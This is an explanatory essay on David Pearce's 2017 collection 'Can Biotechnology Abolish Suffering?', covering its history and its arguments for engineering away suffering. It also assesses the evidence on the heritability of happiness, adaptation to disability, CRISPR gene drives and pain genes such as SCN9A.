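# David Pearce's "Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?" (2017)

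## What is the book, and where did it come from?

*Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017) is a collection of twenty essays by the British philosopher David Pearce. Pearce argues that suffering has a biological basis, that genetic engineering can change that basis, and that people ought to change it to end all involuntary suffering, in themselves and in every other animal that can suffer. He calls this the abolitionist project. By suffering he means physical pain as well as anxiety, jealousy and ordinary disappointment.

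The writer Magnus Vinding chose and edited the essays, and the Neuroethics Foundation of North Carolina published them. Almost everything in the book had already appeared on the web, some of it as early as 2000. The ideas go back to a manifesto Pearce put online in 1995.

### Pearce's vocabulary

A person's hedonic set-point is the average level of mood around which their wellbeing varies over a lifetime. It differs from person to person, and Pearce cites twin studies as evidence that it is partly heritable. The hedonic treadmill is the feedback that tends to return mood to the set-point after good or bad events, so newly-weds and lottery winners end up roughly as cheerful as before. Hedonic zero is the neutral point between unpleasant and pleasant experience.

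Some invented numbers show how these fit together. Suppose agony is minus ten, hedonic zero is 0, and the best moments of an ordinary life are plus ten. Someone with a set-point of plus one will have good and bad days and spend a fair amount of time below zero. Pearce wants people to be born with set-points so high that their worst day is plus twenty and their best is plus forty. They could still tell better from worse, and they would still have a reason to act, because forty is better than twenty. Pearce uses the term "gradients of bliss" for a mind guided by differences between better and worse pleasant states, with no unpleasant ones.

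Pearce is also a negative utilitarian. Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on everyone's wellbeing. Negative utilitarians give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, and in the strict form of the view only suffering counts. "Preventing pain should always trump creating pleasure," Pearce writes in the book's introduction. On that view, lifting everyone out of suffering is what matters morally, and the superhuman bliss is an extra. He adds that people don't have to be utilitarians of any kind to support the project.

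### The 1995 manifesto

Pearce was born in 1959 into a family that had been vegetarian for generations. He won a scholarship to study politics, philosophy and economics at Brasenose College, Oxford, but never finished the degree. He has published mainly on his own websites, where the manifesto was the first work to attract a readership.

Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, divides his case into four chapters: how, why, when, and objections. He proposes eliminating the biological substrates of suffering, first in humans and eventually in every other animal, and predicts that people will do so over the next thousand years or so. He argues that sadness and anxiety spread through natural selection because they helped genes copy themselves, whether or not the creatures carrying those genes were content. Since the hedonic treadmill returns mood to its set-point, neither political reform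 nor private success can raise it for long. Most people, Pearce says, would be "periodically bored, depressed or angst-ridden in a recreated Garden of Eden".

Pearce's plan starts with drugs, as a stopgap. His favourite clue dates from the early 1950s, when doctors at an American sanatorium gave tuberculosis patients a drug called iproniazid. It treated the tuberculosis, and after a few weeks many of the patients also became exceptionally happy. Most had not been depressed beforehand, and the effect did not wear off as they got used to the drug. Pearce insists that this was more than relief at getting well, but he gives no figures, and the claim is hard to test in patients who were recovering from tuberculosis.

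Pearce concludes from the episode that drugs are less addictive when their reward is delayed. A smoker gets the reward about seven seconds after inhaling, and he thinks this is why such a mild pleasure is so addictive. He suggests that crack cocaine would cause far less trouble if it took ten days to work. So he hoped for slow-acting mood drugs that would raise both dopamine, which he associates with drive and pleasure, and serotonin, which he associates with patience and sociability.

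Genetic engineering would then make the change permanent. Pearce wanted gene therapy for the body's ordinary cells and for the germ line (the eggs, sperm and early embryos that pass changes to later generations). One target was the mesolimbic dopamine system, a part of the brain's reward circuitry which he said has only 30,000 to 40,000 neurons. He proposed to multiply those cells and weaken the feedback that restrains them. He also wanted to spread the gene variants of hyperthymic people, the small minority who are consistently happy without being manic.

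For the rest of the living world, he proposed using nanotechnology (microscopic self-copying robots) and viruses that carry new genes into cells. These would find and eliminate the molecular signature of unpleasant experience, much as doctors eradicated smallpox. He guessed that the last such experience on Earth might be a minor pain in some obscure marine invertebrate, and that it would happen well before the end of the fourth millennium.

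Pearce also discusses two other technologies, though they matter less to his case. Electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres clearly work on rats, which will press a lever for the current for days instead of eating, sleeping or having sex. Pearce thought electrical stimulation was a legitimate choice for anyone who wanted it, but worried that readers would mistake it for his whole programme. He uses virtual reality mostly as a thought experiment. He predicts that once software can give everyone any surroundings they want, people will still get bored and miserable, and will finally see that the problem is in their brains.

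In the chapter on timing, Pearce expects change to come more from commercial incentives than from moral concern. Drug companies would treat ever milder forms of unhappiness as medical conditions because doing so was profitable, governments would give up the war on drugs, and parents would start choosing their children's genes. Farm animals would benefit early, since biotechnology would produce meat without them within a century or so.

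Pearce candidly called the manifesto "a hand-waving, cross-disciplinary romp through dauntingly complex specialist topics" and asked readers not to hold the faults of his blueprint against the goal. That is fair up to a point, but he also claims that abolition is technically feasible, which is true only if some blueprint would work, even if his wouldn't.

The current online text is dated 1995 and 2015. According to an opening note, Pearce wrote everything except the later replies to objections in 1995, but a past-tense remark about the drug trade at the turn of the century suggests that he later made small edits to the 1995 text.

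### From manifesto to websites

In early 1998 Pearce and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. According to Pearce's biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, the founders wanted an organisation for transhumanists of all political views, and a more academically respectable movement than the earlier one, which some critics had found cultish. In its founding declaration, the association advocated the wellbeing of "all sentience", including animals, which is a major concern of Pearce's. In 2002 he helped to start a smaller group, the Abolitionist Society, devoted to his own cause of abolishing suffering.

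Pearce put most of his effort into the web. Under the name BLTC Research, he built a group of websites on mood, drugs, genetics and ethics. The main one was HedWeb, which hosts the manifesto. Its index page also lists conference talks, interviews, a diary and a collection of his Quora answers. In 2006, *The End of Suffering*, an article in the general philosophy magazine Philosophy Now, discussed Pearce's proposal alongside the early resistance to anaesthesia, which the city fathers of Zurich had outlawed because they saw pain as God's punishment for sin. Pearce is still best known for the manifesto, which he wrote in 1995, according to his profile on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good.

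The book's opening essay, "The Abolitionist Project", began as two invited talks in 2007, one at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and the other at a conference on happiness. The first line of the web version, HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), still refers to a "talk" about suffering and how to get rid of it. The book replaces "talk" with "essay", and the lines that follow are almost identical.

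### Vinding's selection

Vinding had little sympathy for Pearce's ideas at first. In his preface to Pearce's collection, signed in Copenhagen in August 2017, he recalls watching a YouTube introduction to transhumanism in late 2013 and thinking, "That stuff sounds simplistic!" The video had also made him curious, so he read on, and he gives several reasons for changing his mind.

One reason is that Pearce puts the relief of suffering first, in a line of thinkers that Vinding traces from the Buddha to Karl Popper. Another is his ambition to abolish suffering throughout the living world, while most people would settle for reducing it. Vinding spends longest on Pearce's view of the mind, which he calls the master key to Pearce's philosophy. Pearce holds that everything a person experiences, including the world that seems to lie outside, is a physical state inside that person's head, a "world-simulation".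 If suffering is always a physical structure in somebody's brain, and genes shape that structure, then abolishing it is an engineering problem.

Nobody knows how to edit most physical states of the brain, such as memories, so a state being physical doesn't mean we can fix it. Vinding's point works better as an explanation of why Pearce looks to biology than as evidence that a biological approach will work. Vinding also notes that Pearce acknowledges social causes of misery, such as discrimination, and wants people to address both these and the biological causes.

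Vinding, already an admirer of Pearce, says he picked the essays he considers Pearce's most important. He dedicated his book *Effective Altruism* (Vinding, 2018) to Pearce, and has since made a career in the same field. Sentientism's *Magnus Vinding* profile lists his books on veganism, speciesism and suffering-focused ethics, and says he co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020.

According to the preface, all of the essays had appeared on Pearce's sites and none had appeared in book form. The second claim is slightly inaccurate, since a version of "The Biointelligence Explosion" came out in 2012 in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume from the academic publisher Springer.

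The free PDF is marked copyright 2017 and 2018. AudiobooksNow lists an audiobook released on 30 August 2019, read by Brandon Woodall and lasting a little over seventeen and a half hours. A later listing by the audiobook service Storytel gives the Neuroethics Foundation as copyright holder. Neither the title page nor the listings include information about what the Foundation is or who runs it, so its connection with Pearce and Vinding is unclear.

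### What the book contains

Vinding arranged the essays by subject. Within each part, the table lists them by first date, not in the book's order. Where the contents page has two dates, the second marks a revision.

| Part | Essays |
|---|---|
| I. The Abolitionist Project | Brave New World? (2000); Utopian Surgery (2004/2008); The Abolitionist Project (2007); Utopian Neuroscience (2008); The Reproductive Revolution (2009); High-Tech Jainism (2014) |
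| II. Bioethics | The Pinprick Argument (2005); Life in the Far North (2006); Utilitarian Bioethics (2006/2016); Population Ethics, Aggregate Welfare, and the Repugnant Conclusion (2007/2015); On Utilitronium Shockwaves Versus Gradients of Bliss (2013); On Classical Versus Negative Utilitarianism (2013) |
| III. Non-Human Animals | Reprogramming Predators (2009/2015); The Antispeciesist Revolution (2012); A Welfare State for Elephants? (2012/2015); Compassionate Biology (2016) |
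| IV. Consciousness | Terminological Note for Philosophers (2000); Non-Materialist Physicalism (2014/2017) |
| V. The Sentience Explosion | Humans and Intelligent Machines (2012/2016); The Biointelligence Explosion (2012/2016) |

In Part I, Pearce makes his main case, that abolishing suffering is feasible and that people with very different values have reason to want it, and answers many objections. Part II is moral philosophy, mostly about the differences between negative utilitarianism and classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering alike. In Part III, he argues that people should stop harming other animals and start helping them, including wild ones, from elephants to insects.

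Part IV is the most speculative. It presents a theory of consciousness that Pearce calls "bizarre", which implies that digital computers cannot be conscious in any interesting way. Part V addresses the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines that can improve themselves soon far surpass humans. Pearce instead expects humans to improve themselves by editing their own genes, and to reach what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence, which would understand first-person experience as well as formal problems. The first of the two appendices deals with objections, and the second consists of questions and answers.

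The book is a selection of talks and web pages from nearly two decades, so the same ideas recur several times. Eleven of the twenty essays have a first date before 2012, the year the gene-editing method CRISPR arrived, and only "Compassionate Biology" has one after 2014. Pearce revised seven of the essays in 2015 or later, but the opening essay, which contains the central argument, is dated only 2007.

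Some of those ideas changed over the years. In the manifesto, Pearce mostly writes about sabotaging the hedonic treadmill, and once about dismantling it for ever, though he also mentions set-points far above today's. By the 2007 essay, he has settled on the milder plan of keeping the treadmill and raising the set-point.

The timetable changed more. In 1995, Pearce thought the last unpleasant experience might not come until late in the fourth millennium, and he doubted it would come by the end of the third. In the book's introduction, he says it may be only "a few centuries from now", and that after this century, experience below hedonic zero can be optional.

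## How does the book argue that suffering can and should be abolished?

Pearce sets out the main argument in the opening essay, "The Abolitionist Project". He argues that we could end suffering, that we ought to do so whatever ethical theory we hold, and that it will probably happen anyway because parents will choose happier children.

### Why not just improve society?

Pearce repeats the manifesto's claim that social reform can't raise mood for long, and says that genes limit how happy people can be. Even if people got eternal youth and unlimited wealth, he sees no evidence that they would feel much better on average than hunter-gatherers did. He cites twin studies and points out that suicide rates typically fall in wartime. He also says that people who become quadriplegic in an accident are typically no more and no less unhappy six months later than they were before it.

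Evidence supports the claim that mood is partly heritable. In *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, Bartels (2015) found thirty twin and family studies, with heritability estimates ranging from 0 to 64%. Her average for overall wellbeing was 36%. Another meta-analysis, covering more than 30,000 twins, put it at 40%, according to *Genetics, personality and wellbeing*, which also reports that genes account for most of the stability in people's wellbeing over time, roughly as you'd expect if people have set-points.

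Heritability doesn't limit how far average happiness can rise. A heritability of 40% means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation among the people studied, in the conditions they live in. Height is much more heritable than happiness, yet average height rose in many countries during the twentieth century as people ate better. Twin studies also usually compare people within one country, so they miss anything that affects mood across the whole country.

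Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, estimated what a twin study of the whole world would find. National averages differ a lot: on a scale from 0 to 10, people in Afghanistan rate their lives at about 2.4 and people in Finland at about 7.8. Nobody has twin data for every country, so the researchers simulated twins in 157 of them, using each country's real average and spread. Within each country they set the correlation at 0.38 for identical twins and 0.19 for fraternal twins. When they pooled the countries, the correlations rose to 0.50 and 0.34, because both twins in a pair share their country's average. The standard formulas then divide up the variation:

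- Genes: 2 × (0.50 − 0.34) = 0.32
- Shared environment: 2 × 0.34 − 0.50 = 0.18
- Individual environment and measurement error: 1 − 0.50 = 0.50

Within one country, the same formulas estimate the effect of shared environment as zero. So on these figures, the country you live in matters a bit more than half as much as your genes. However, the method treats every difference between countries as environmental. It also uses people's judgements of their lives, and Pearce could fairly reply that he is talking about how people feel from hour to hour.

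His claim about quadriplegia has weaker support. The best-known evidence for this kind of adaptation is a study by Philip Brickman and colleagues of lottery winners and people with spinal injuries. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* lists it among the cross-sectional studies, which look at people at one point in time and so can't compare the same person before and after. The psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues, who looked at changes over time, concluded that people with severe disabilities "did not fully adapt even after many years" (quoted in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*).

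More recently, Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, followed more than 3,500 older Europeans who had started to have difficulty with basic daily activities. Their wellbeing fell at the onset and, on average, recovered if the disability was short-lived but much less if it lasted. Most of these people were far less disabled than a quadriplegic. *Quality of life and subjective well-being comparison* reports that Chinese patients with chronic spinal injuries were less satisfied with their lives than healthy people. Even the adaptation researchers find may partly reflect people changing how they use life satisfaction scales, as *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* argues.

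Pearce is wrong about severe disability, at least as a general rule, and he underrates how much social conditions can affect suffering. But I don't think his case for biotechnology depends on either point.

Pearce's argument that reform alone won't abolish suffering requires only that some people will be miserable in any society, and many people are depressed even in Finland.

### Electrodes, drugs or genes?

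Pearce considers three technologies that could get past the ceiling. One is wireheading, the electrical stimulation he discussed in the manifesto. It harms nobody else, and he says the pleasure is as good after two days as after two minutes. But wireheads wouldn't want to raise children, so evolution would select against them. Constant, uniform bliss would also make them insensitive to their surroundings. He doesn't rule out wireheading for the distant future, when machines might do all the unpleasant work, but he thinks it is more prudent for now to aim for happiness and intelligence together.

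Pearce's next option is designer drugs. Smokers settle on a level of nicotine and don't keep raising the dose, and the ideal drug would work the same way. Pearce thinks the technical problems can be solved, "though I won't try to show this here". His main objection is that everyone would need the drugs from birth until death, and he thinks it would be better to be born healthy.

That leaves genetic engineering, which Pearce prefers. Hyperthymic people show that someone can be very happy almost all the time and still be energetic, productive and responsive to events. As in the manifesto, he would spread that temperament to everyone, and he suggests going further by adding extra copies of the genes that promote it.

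Pearce has two main reasons for raising the hedonic set-point instead of aiming for uniform bliss. People would keep their critical judgement, because they could still tell when something was going badly. They would also keep their values. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could still do so while enjoying both far more. Supporters of Manchester United and Manchester City can't all get the result they want, but a higher set-point would make both groups happier whoever won.

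### Could a smaller pleasure do the work of pain?

On a scale where −100 is the worst agony, 0 is hedonic zero and +100 is the best feeling possible, a cook today might drop from +5 to −18 when she touches a hot pan. A hypothetical cook whose mood always stays between +70 and +100 drops from +95 to +72 instead. She lets go, her mood recovers, and next time she uses a cloth. Both cooks' moods fall by 23 points, so both have the same drop to learn from.

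If you add the same amount *c* to the value of every outcome, the gap between any two stays the same: (*a* + *c*) − (*b* + *c*) = *a* − *b*. Anyone who chooses only by comparing outcomes will therefore make the same choices. Pearce points to people who are never happy, such as some lifelong depressives, but who still act on the difference between bad and worse.

He also separates nociception, the detection of damage, from the feeling of pain. Engineers can program a robot to avoid acid without it feeling anything. Pearce acknowledges that children born unable to feel pain often suffer life-threatening injuries, but they lack the warning as well as the feeling. Their injuries show that people need some effective warning, but not that it has to hurt. Pearce proposes either a scale made up entirely of pleasures, as in the cook's case, or artificial devices that detect and avoid damage for us.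 In the meantime, parents could choose gene variants that make pain milder, though he accepts that this would reduce suffering rather than abolish it.

The cook's case is easier than some others. Suppose a footballer breaks an ankle in a match. Playing on would normally be worth +98 to him, and sitting out is worth +85. If the injury lowers the value of playing by 10 points, he is still better off playing, at +88. It has to lower it by more than 13 before he'll stop, and a burst appendix may have to lower it even further. All these warnings have to fit within 30 points, alongside everything else he cares about. That might be possible, but it requires a finely graded scale, and nobody has shown that a brain could work with one.

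Pearce's claim that only differences in mood matter for an intelligent response to the world is also in some tension with his claim that depressed people lack motivation and happy people have more of it. The second claim would mean that the absolute level of mood affects behaviour too. This may well work in his favour, since his future people would be at the happy end of the scale, but it means we can't assume that someone at +72 would react as we do at −18.

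Pearce says that relying on artificial devices would be a problem only if the feeling of suffering were essential to avoiding harm. The robot is good evidence that some systems can avoid harm without it, but whether a brain like ours can is an open question. The example of hyperthymic people doesn't settle it, because they still feel pain when they touch a hot pan.

### Why should everyone want this?

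Pearce thinks people with very different ethical views should support the project. For classical utilitarians, it is just "Bentham plus biotechnology", a reference to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Buddhists give priority to suffering, so they would struggle to object in principle to a technology that relieves it. Christians, Jews and Muslims believe in an infinitely merciful God, and Pearce says it would seem blasphemous to suppose that God's benevolence is more limited than ours.

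Pearce has a longer argument for everyone else. When you've just caught your hand in a door, art and friendship still matter, but stopping the pain is more urgent. Nothing in physics makes any one person or the present moment special, so Pearce concludes that we should treat comparable suffering in any creature as equally urgent. People two hundred years ago could do little about most suffering, but he says that once we can prevent it, we become complicit in it if we don't.

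Pearce's appeal to physics does little to support his argument. Nothing in physics makes my children matter more than yours, yet most people still think I owe more to mine. But Pearce could rely on a weaker premise, that other creatures' agony matters a great deal and we should prevent it if we can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. Few people would reject that. However, examples of agony only support abolishing agony, and Pearce also wants to abolish boredom and disappointment.

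A well-known objection to Pearce's negative utilitarianism is that if only suffering counts, the best thing anyone could do would be to destroy the world painlessly. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this in 1958 in reply to Karl Popper, asking whether a "benevolent world-exploder" would be the saviour of mankind. Knutsson (2019) traces the argument back to 1955, when the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius used it against his own theory.

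In the pinprick version, the world contains only happiness apart from one pinprick. Strict negative utilitarianism implies that it would be better if life had never arisen in such a world. Pearce discusses this in BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument*, one of the book's essays on ethics. One possible answer is that a pinprick is too minor to count as suffering, but Pearce admits that this looks ad hoc, because somebody then has to say where suffering begins. He also considers giving happiness some weight, which he says is more plausible but no longer pure negative utilitarianism.

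Pearce replies that classical utilitarians have a similar problem. If the world's pleasures and pains balanced exactly, one more pinprick would tip the total below zero, and they too would have to prefer destroying the world. That's true, but classical utilitarians get this result only when the balance is that close or already negative, while strict negative utilitarians get it in any world that contains suffering.

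Pearce's main answer is that negative utilitarians should argue against plotting to destroy the world, because it would cause distress and would certainly fail. He thinks they will prevent more suffering by working with everyone else towards happier lives, and that their theory will become irrelevant if biotechnology eventually makes even a pinprick of discomfort impossible. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't answer the objection to their theory, because Pearce concedes that a negative utilitarian would have to accept painless destruction if it were possible. The objection does much less damage to the abolitionist project, which people can support without being negative utilitarians.

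### Will parents make it happen?

In "The Reproductive Revolution", Pearce argues that parents will increasingly choose their children's genes. He expects few to choose a tendency to depression or anxiety, so those tendencies will become rarer. He therefore argues that the human part of the project doesn't need a world government or a mass conversion to his ethics.

Pearce asks readers to imagine setting their future child's average mood on a 10-point scale. In his informal polls, most people choose 8 or 9, and many choose 10. In "High-Tech Jainism" he uses a scale from −10 to +10 and reports an average choice of +7 or +8. He calls the first polls unscientific, and they also leave out any drawbacks. Someone who picks a 9 in conversation might decide differently if it meant IVF, a large bill and a small risk of something going wrong.

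The polls also don't show that mood would keep rising. If everyone chooses an 8 on today's scale, the average goes to 8 and stops there. For mood to keep rising, the next generation would have to treat that 8 as normal and choose something higher for their own children. Pearce expects this, as enhancements come to be seen as standard treatment, but he says it is unclear where the process would level off. He makes a good point that happiness differs from height. If all parents choose taller children, nobody gains an advantage, but a happier child is better off even if every other child is happier too.

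Pearce says the parental-choice argument "isn't decisive". He acknowledges that teenagers will go on having unplanned babies, and that billions of people may refuse the technology for religious reasons or out of habit. He replies that medicine will eventually stop people ageing, and that the Earth will then fill up, so births will have to become rare and tightly controlled. He thinks people who do create a child are unlikely to give it the old genes for misery.

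This reply takes Pearce a long way from free choices by individual parents, to collective control of reproduction, possibly including compulsory contraception, which he admits sounds "truly sinister". It also depends on a second technology that may never arrive. If births are rare because hardly anyone dies, most people will have been born with the old genes, so changing the next generation would do little for the average. Pearce would then have to rely on gene therapy for adults, which he expects people to use but which isn't part of the parental-choice argument.

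Parents won't do anything for wild animals, so Pearce accepts that helping them would take a global programme. He hopes it will become cheap enough that even weakly benevolent people will support it. He says most shoppers will pay a penny more for free-range eggs, but sales fall sharply if the difference is 20 pence.

### Is resistance to the project like resistance to anaesthesia?

Pearce's favourite historical comparison is with the arrival of ether in 1846 and chloroform in 1847. BLTC Research's *Utopian Surgery*, another essay in the book, describes the doctors and clergymen who thought that surgery and childbirth ought to hurt. Some cited Genesis, where God tells Eve that she will bring forth children in sorrow. James Young Simpson, the Edinburgh professor who pioneered chloroform in childbirth, answered that God had put Adam into a deep sleep before removing his rib. A Dr Ashwell objected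 that this happened before there was any pain in the world. Pearce thinks people make the same kind of argument today when they say that emotional pain must serve some essential purpose.

Pearce concedes that critics of anaesthesia were right that pain can help doctors with diagnosis and that nobody properly understood the risks. In Victorian Britain, chloroform killed about 1 in 2,500 patients and ether about 1 in 15,000, compared with about 1 in 250,000 for anaesthesia in the UK when Pearce was writing. One early victim was Hannah Greener, a fifteen-year-old who died in 1848 while having a toenail removed. Pearce also says that religious opposition was less widespread than some historians later suggested. In "The Reproductive Revolution", he finds it hard to imagine planned parenthood ever becoming as common as anaesthetics are in surgery.

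Changing a child's genes also differs from anaesthesia, which wears off and which the patient can usually agree to. The child can't agree to the change and may pass it on. Pearce answers that ordinary reproduction is also an untested genetic experiment, and that once nobody can suffer, mistakes will no longer hurt anyone. But the second point holds only after the project has succeeded, and until then mistakes could hurt people a great deal. The size of the gamble depends partly on how good life is now. Pearce says most people's mood stays close to hedonic zero, while *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* reports that most people are happy, which would give them more to lose.

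### Brave New World and the value of hardship

Pearce rejects the comparison many readers will make with Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which a world state keeps people docile with a drug called soma. He argues that Huxley's characters aren't very happy. They still have gloomy thoughts, which they suppress with soma, and the state conditions some of them as infants with electric shocks. Their society is stagnant because its rulers suppress science and literature. Pearce expects a society that adopted his proposal to be dynamic, because happier people tend to explore more and find more things rewarding.

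That deals fairly well with the worry about stagnation, but less well with the worry about grief. Pearce states this second worry well himself. If a friend said your death might make him sad but wouldn't spoil his whole day, you'd think he wasn't much of a friend. Pearce answers that future drugs and genes could make people more loving and better able to live up to their own ideals. But under his plan, even someone who has just lost a child would feel better than anyone does today. They might still stop work, talk about the child for years and look after the rest of the family. People will disagree about whether that covers everything that matters in grief or whether the pain is part of loving someone, and Pearce's biology can't settle the question.

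Huxley also worried about who would be in charge. In Brave New World, the state decides who is born and with what abilities. Pearce rejects its caste system and hopes for democratic oversight, but his answer to the problem of unplanned births also leads to collective control over births, which makes Huxley's worry harder for him to answer.

Pearce responds to the claim that suffering builds character by arguing that better mood makes people more motivated and resilient, while prolonged low mood makes them helpless. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks depression builds character, but most people who value hardship mean something milder, such as failing an exam or getting through a bad year, which they think teaches patience or sympathy. Pearce's future people could still fail exams, and would feel somewhat less happy when they did. It is hard to say whether they would learn as much sympathy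 from that. Pearce finds no evidence that hyperthymic people are less empathetic than depressives, but hyperthymic people have all had some experience of pain.

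## What did CRISPR add, and has the genetics held up?

In 1995 Pearce relied on future nanotechnology to reach wild animals, because nobody had a cheap way to change their genes. CRISPR has since provided one. It uses a short strand of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme, usually Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable the gene or copy in a new sequence that biologists have supplied.

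Pearce kept the same goal and ethics but changed his view of the cost, the timing and which animals people could help first.

### Where gene editing enters the book

In the introduction, Pearce says that natural selection didn't design organisms to be happy and that CRISPR "can repair the deficit". In "High-Tech Jainism" (2014), he says that choosing embryos helps only people who haven't been born yet, but he expects CRISPR to let adults edit their own genomes as well. He says they wouldn't need to understand genetics, just as people can use a computer without writing machine code.

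Pearce gives an example in "The Biointelligence Explosion" (revised 2016). Extra copies of the gene NR2B make mice learn faster, but also seem to make them more sensitive to pain. Someone who wanted the faster learning without the added sensitivity might add a low-pain version of another gene, SCN9A, to the nerve cells that detect damage. Pearce admits that each fix may require another, and that there will probably be accidents and "personal tragedies".

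Doctors can now edit some of a living patient's cells. In 2025 an American team treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editing therapy designed for his rare mutation. But that therapy corrected one known mutation in the liver, which is among the easiest organs to reach. Improving someone's mood would require editing brain cells, and doctors would first need to know which genes to change.

The essay that depends most on CRISPR is BLTC's *Compassionate Biology* (2016), in which Pearce proposes using gene drives to reduce suffering in whole wild species.

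### How a gene drive works

Animals that reproduce sexually have two copies of most genes and pass on one of them, so a new variant normally reaches half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive reaches nearly all of them:

1. Biologists insert a package into one chromosome. It contains the gene for Cas9, the guide RNA and whatever change they want to spread.
2. The animal mates with an ordinary one, and their offspring inherit one chromosome with the package and one without.
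3. In the cells that will become the offspring's eggs or sperm, Cas9 cuts the ordinary chromosome at the matching place.
4. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the other chromosome, package included.
5. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so the next generation inherits it too, and the process repeats.

Suppose that copying always works, that animals mate at random and that the drive does them no harm. An animal can then pass on the ordinary version of the gene only if it inherited that version from both parents. If the ordinary version has frequency *p*, the chance of that is *p* × *p*, so its frequency in the next generation is *p*². For a drive that starts at 1%, *p* goes from 0.99 to 0.98, then to 0.96, and so on:

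| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive frequency (%) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 14.9 | 27.5 | 47.4 | 72.4 | 92.4 | 99.4 |

An ordinary harmless variant would still be at about 1%. Nine elephant generations take over two centuries, which fits Pearce's estimate of two or three centuries. He estimates two or three decades for a small, fast-breeding vertebrate and two or three years for a fast-breeding insect. Before CRISPR, he had assumed that elephants would get help long before mice or insects did, but gene drives reverse that order.

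Real gene drives spread less well than the table shows. A drive that harms its carriers spreads more slowly. When it is rare, it can still spread if its carriers have more than half the usual number of offspring, because they pass it to twice the share of their offspring that would inherit an ordinary gene.

Resistance is a bigger problem. Sometimes the cell joins the cut ends together instead of copying the package, which can leave a small mutation that stops the guide RNA from recognising the site. If that happens after 5% of cuts, about 5% of the population's copies of the gene end up resistant. That share stays about the same if the drive is harmless, but if the drive is harmful, animals with resistant copies have more offspring, and over many generations those copies can replace the drive.

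Pearce knows this and suggests targeting parts of a gene that animals can't survive without, so that most resistant mutations would be harmful to the animals carrying them, and releasing new drives when old ones stop working. The first suggestion doesn't help against resistant mutations that leave the gene functional.

### A "low pain" biosphere

The gene SCN9A codes for Nav1.7, a sodium channel that helps nerve cells send pain signals. People with rare mutations that disable both copies of the gene feel no pain. Other mutations make the channel overactive and cause attacks of extreme pain. Pearce says that some versions of the gene leave people with unusually mild pain and no serious disadvantage. He proposes finding equivalent versions in each wild species and spreading them with gene drives. This would produce a "low pain" biosphere, which he distinguishes from the "no pain" biosphere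 he ultimately wants.

Pearce has good reason not to start by abolishing pain. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that follows human genetic technologies, carries an account of a ten-year-old street performer in Pakistan who walked on burning coals and stabbed himself with knives without flinching. He died just after turning 14, from injuries he suffered when he jumped off a building to impress his friends. Several of his relatives had never felt pain either, and researchers found SCN9A mutations in all of them.

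So the plan depends on the milder versions, and the evidence for those is thin. In "High-Tech Jainism", Pearce cites a 2010 paper by Frank Reimann and colleagues, who found that people with one common variant of SCN9A reported somewhat more pain than others. That supports the idea that the gene affects how much pain people feel. But the average difference between groups was small, and nobody has shown that a common version of SCN9A makes pain "little worse than a useful bodily signalling mechanism", as Pearce hopes.

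In 2019, after the book came out, doctors described a better example for Pearce. Jo Cameron, a 71-year-old Scottish woman, had felt almost no pain in her life and scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She has an unusual deletion near FAAH, a gene that helps break down one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals, and a less active version of FAAH. Pearce had already listed a FAAH variant among the genes that people might spread with gene drives. Cameron has led a full life, which is encouraging, but she is one person with a family and doctors to look after her, and she is forgetful and sometimes burns herself without noticing.

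Medical researchers have tried to get the benefits of the SCN9A mutations without the dangers. *Could CRISPR Gene-Editing Technology Be an Answer to Chronic Pain* (Collins, 2021) describes an experiment in which a modified form of CRISPR switched off a gene in the relevant nerve cells of mice and blocked pain signals. The change was not heritable. Drugs that block Nav1.7, the channel SCN9A encodes, have mostly disappointed in human trials. In January 2025, suzetrigine became the first drug of this general kind approved for American patients. It treats short-term pain by blocking a related channel, Nav1.8.

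SCN9A remains central to Pearce's case. It is the first gene he discusses in his slides for *Paradise-Engineering* (2020), where he writes, "Nociception is vital, pain is optional." *Gene Drives & the Engineering of a Kinder Biosphere* (2026), on his site HedWeb, gives a more cautious timeline, calling an SCN9A drive "a long-range research target, not an imminent application". It also describes spreading a version of the gene like those found in people who feel no pain, which is riskier than what Pearce proposed in the book.

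### What would it cost?

Pearce puts the price at about $10,000 or less per species. He estimates that "a happy non-human biosphere" would cost several hundred million dollars, plus perhaps several million a year to maintain.

These figures are inconsistent. At $10,000 per species, $300 million would cover 30,000 species and $900 million would cover 90,000. That might be enough for the vertebrates, but Pearce also wants to help insects and marine invertebrates, and biologists have named about a million insect species alone, which would cost $10 billion. That is still cheap for what he promises, so the error in the total wouldn't matter much if the price per species were right.

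Pearce's figure of $10,000 per species is almost certainly too low. It is roughly what he says a skilled amateur would spend on molecular tools. It leaves out finding the right gene, checking that the animals stay healthy, running field trials and getting permission, though he says elsewhere in the essay that pilot studies and long-term monitoring are necessary. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $17.5 million, enough for 1,750 species at Pearce's price, to Target Malaria, a project developing gene drives for a few closely related African mosquitoes.

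Pearce's earlier plan for elephants costs much more per animal but is much more believable. In "A Welfare State for Elephants?", he allows up to $5,000 a year for each of Africa's roughly 500,000 elephants, or $2.5 billion a year. Most would need only tracking, vaccinations and sometimes contraception, at a few hundred dollars each. The rest would pay for work such as rescuing orphaned calves, feeding herds in droughts and fitting old elephants with false teeth. Elephants get six sets of molars, and when the last wears down, usually in their late fifties, they can no longer chew properly and starve.

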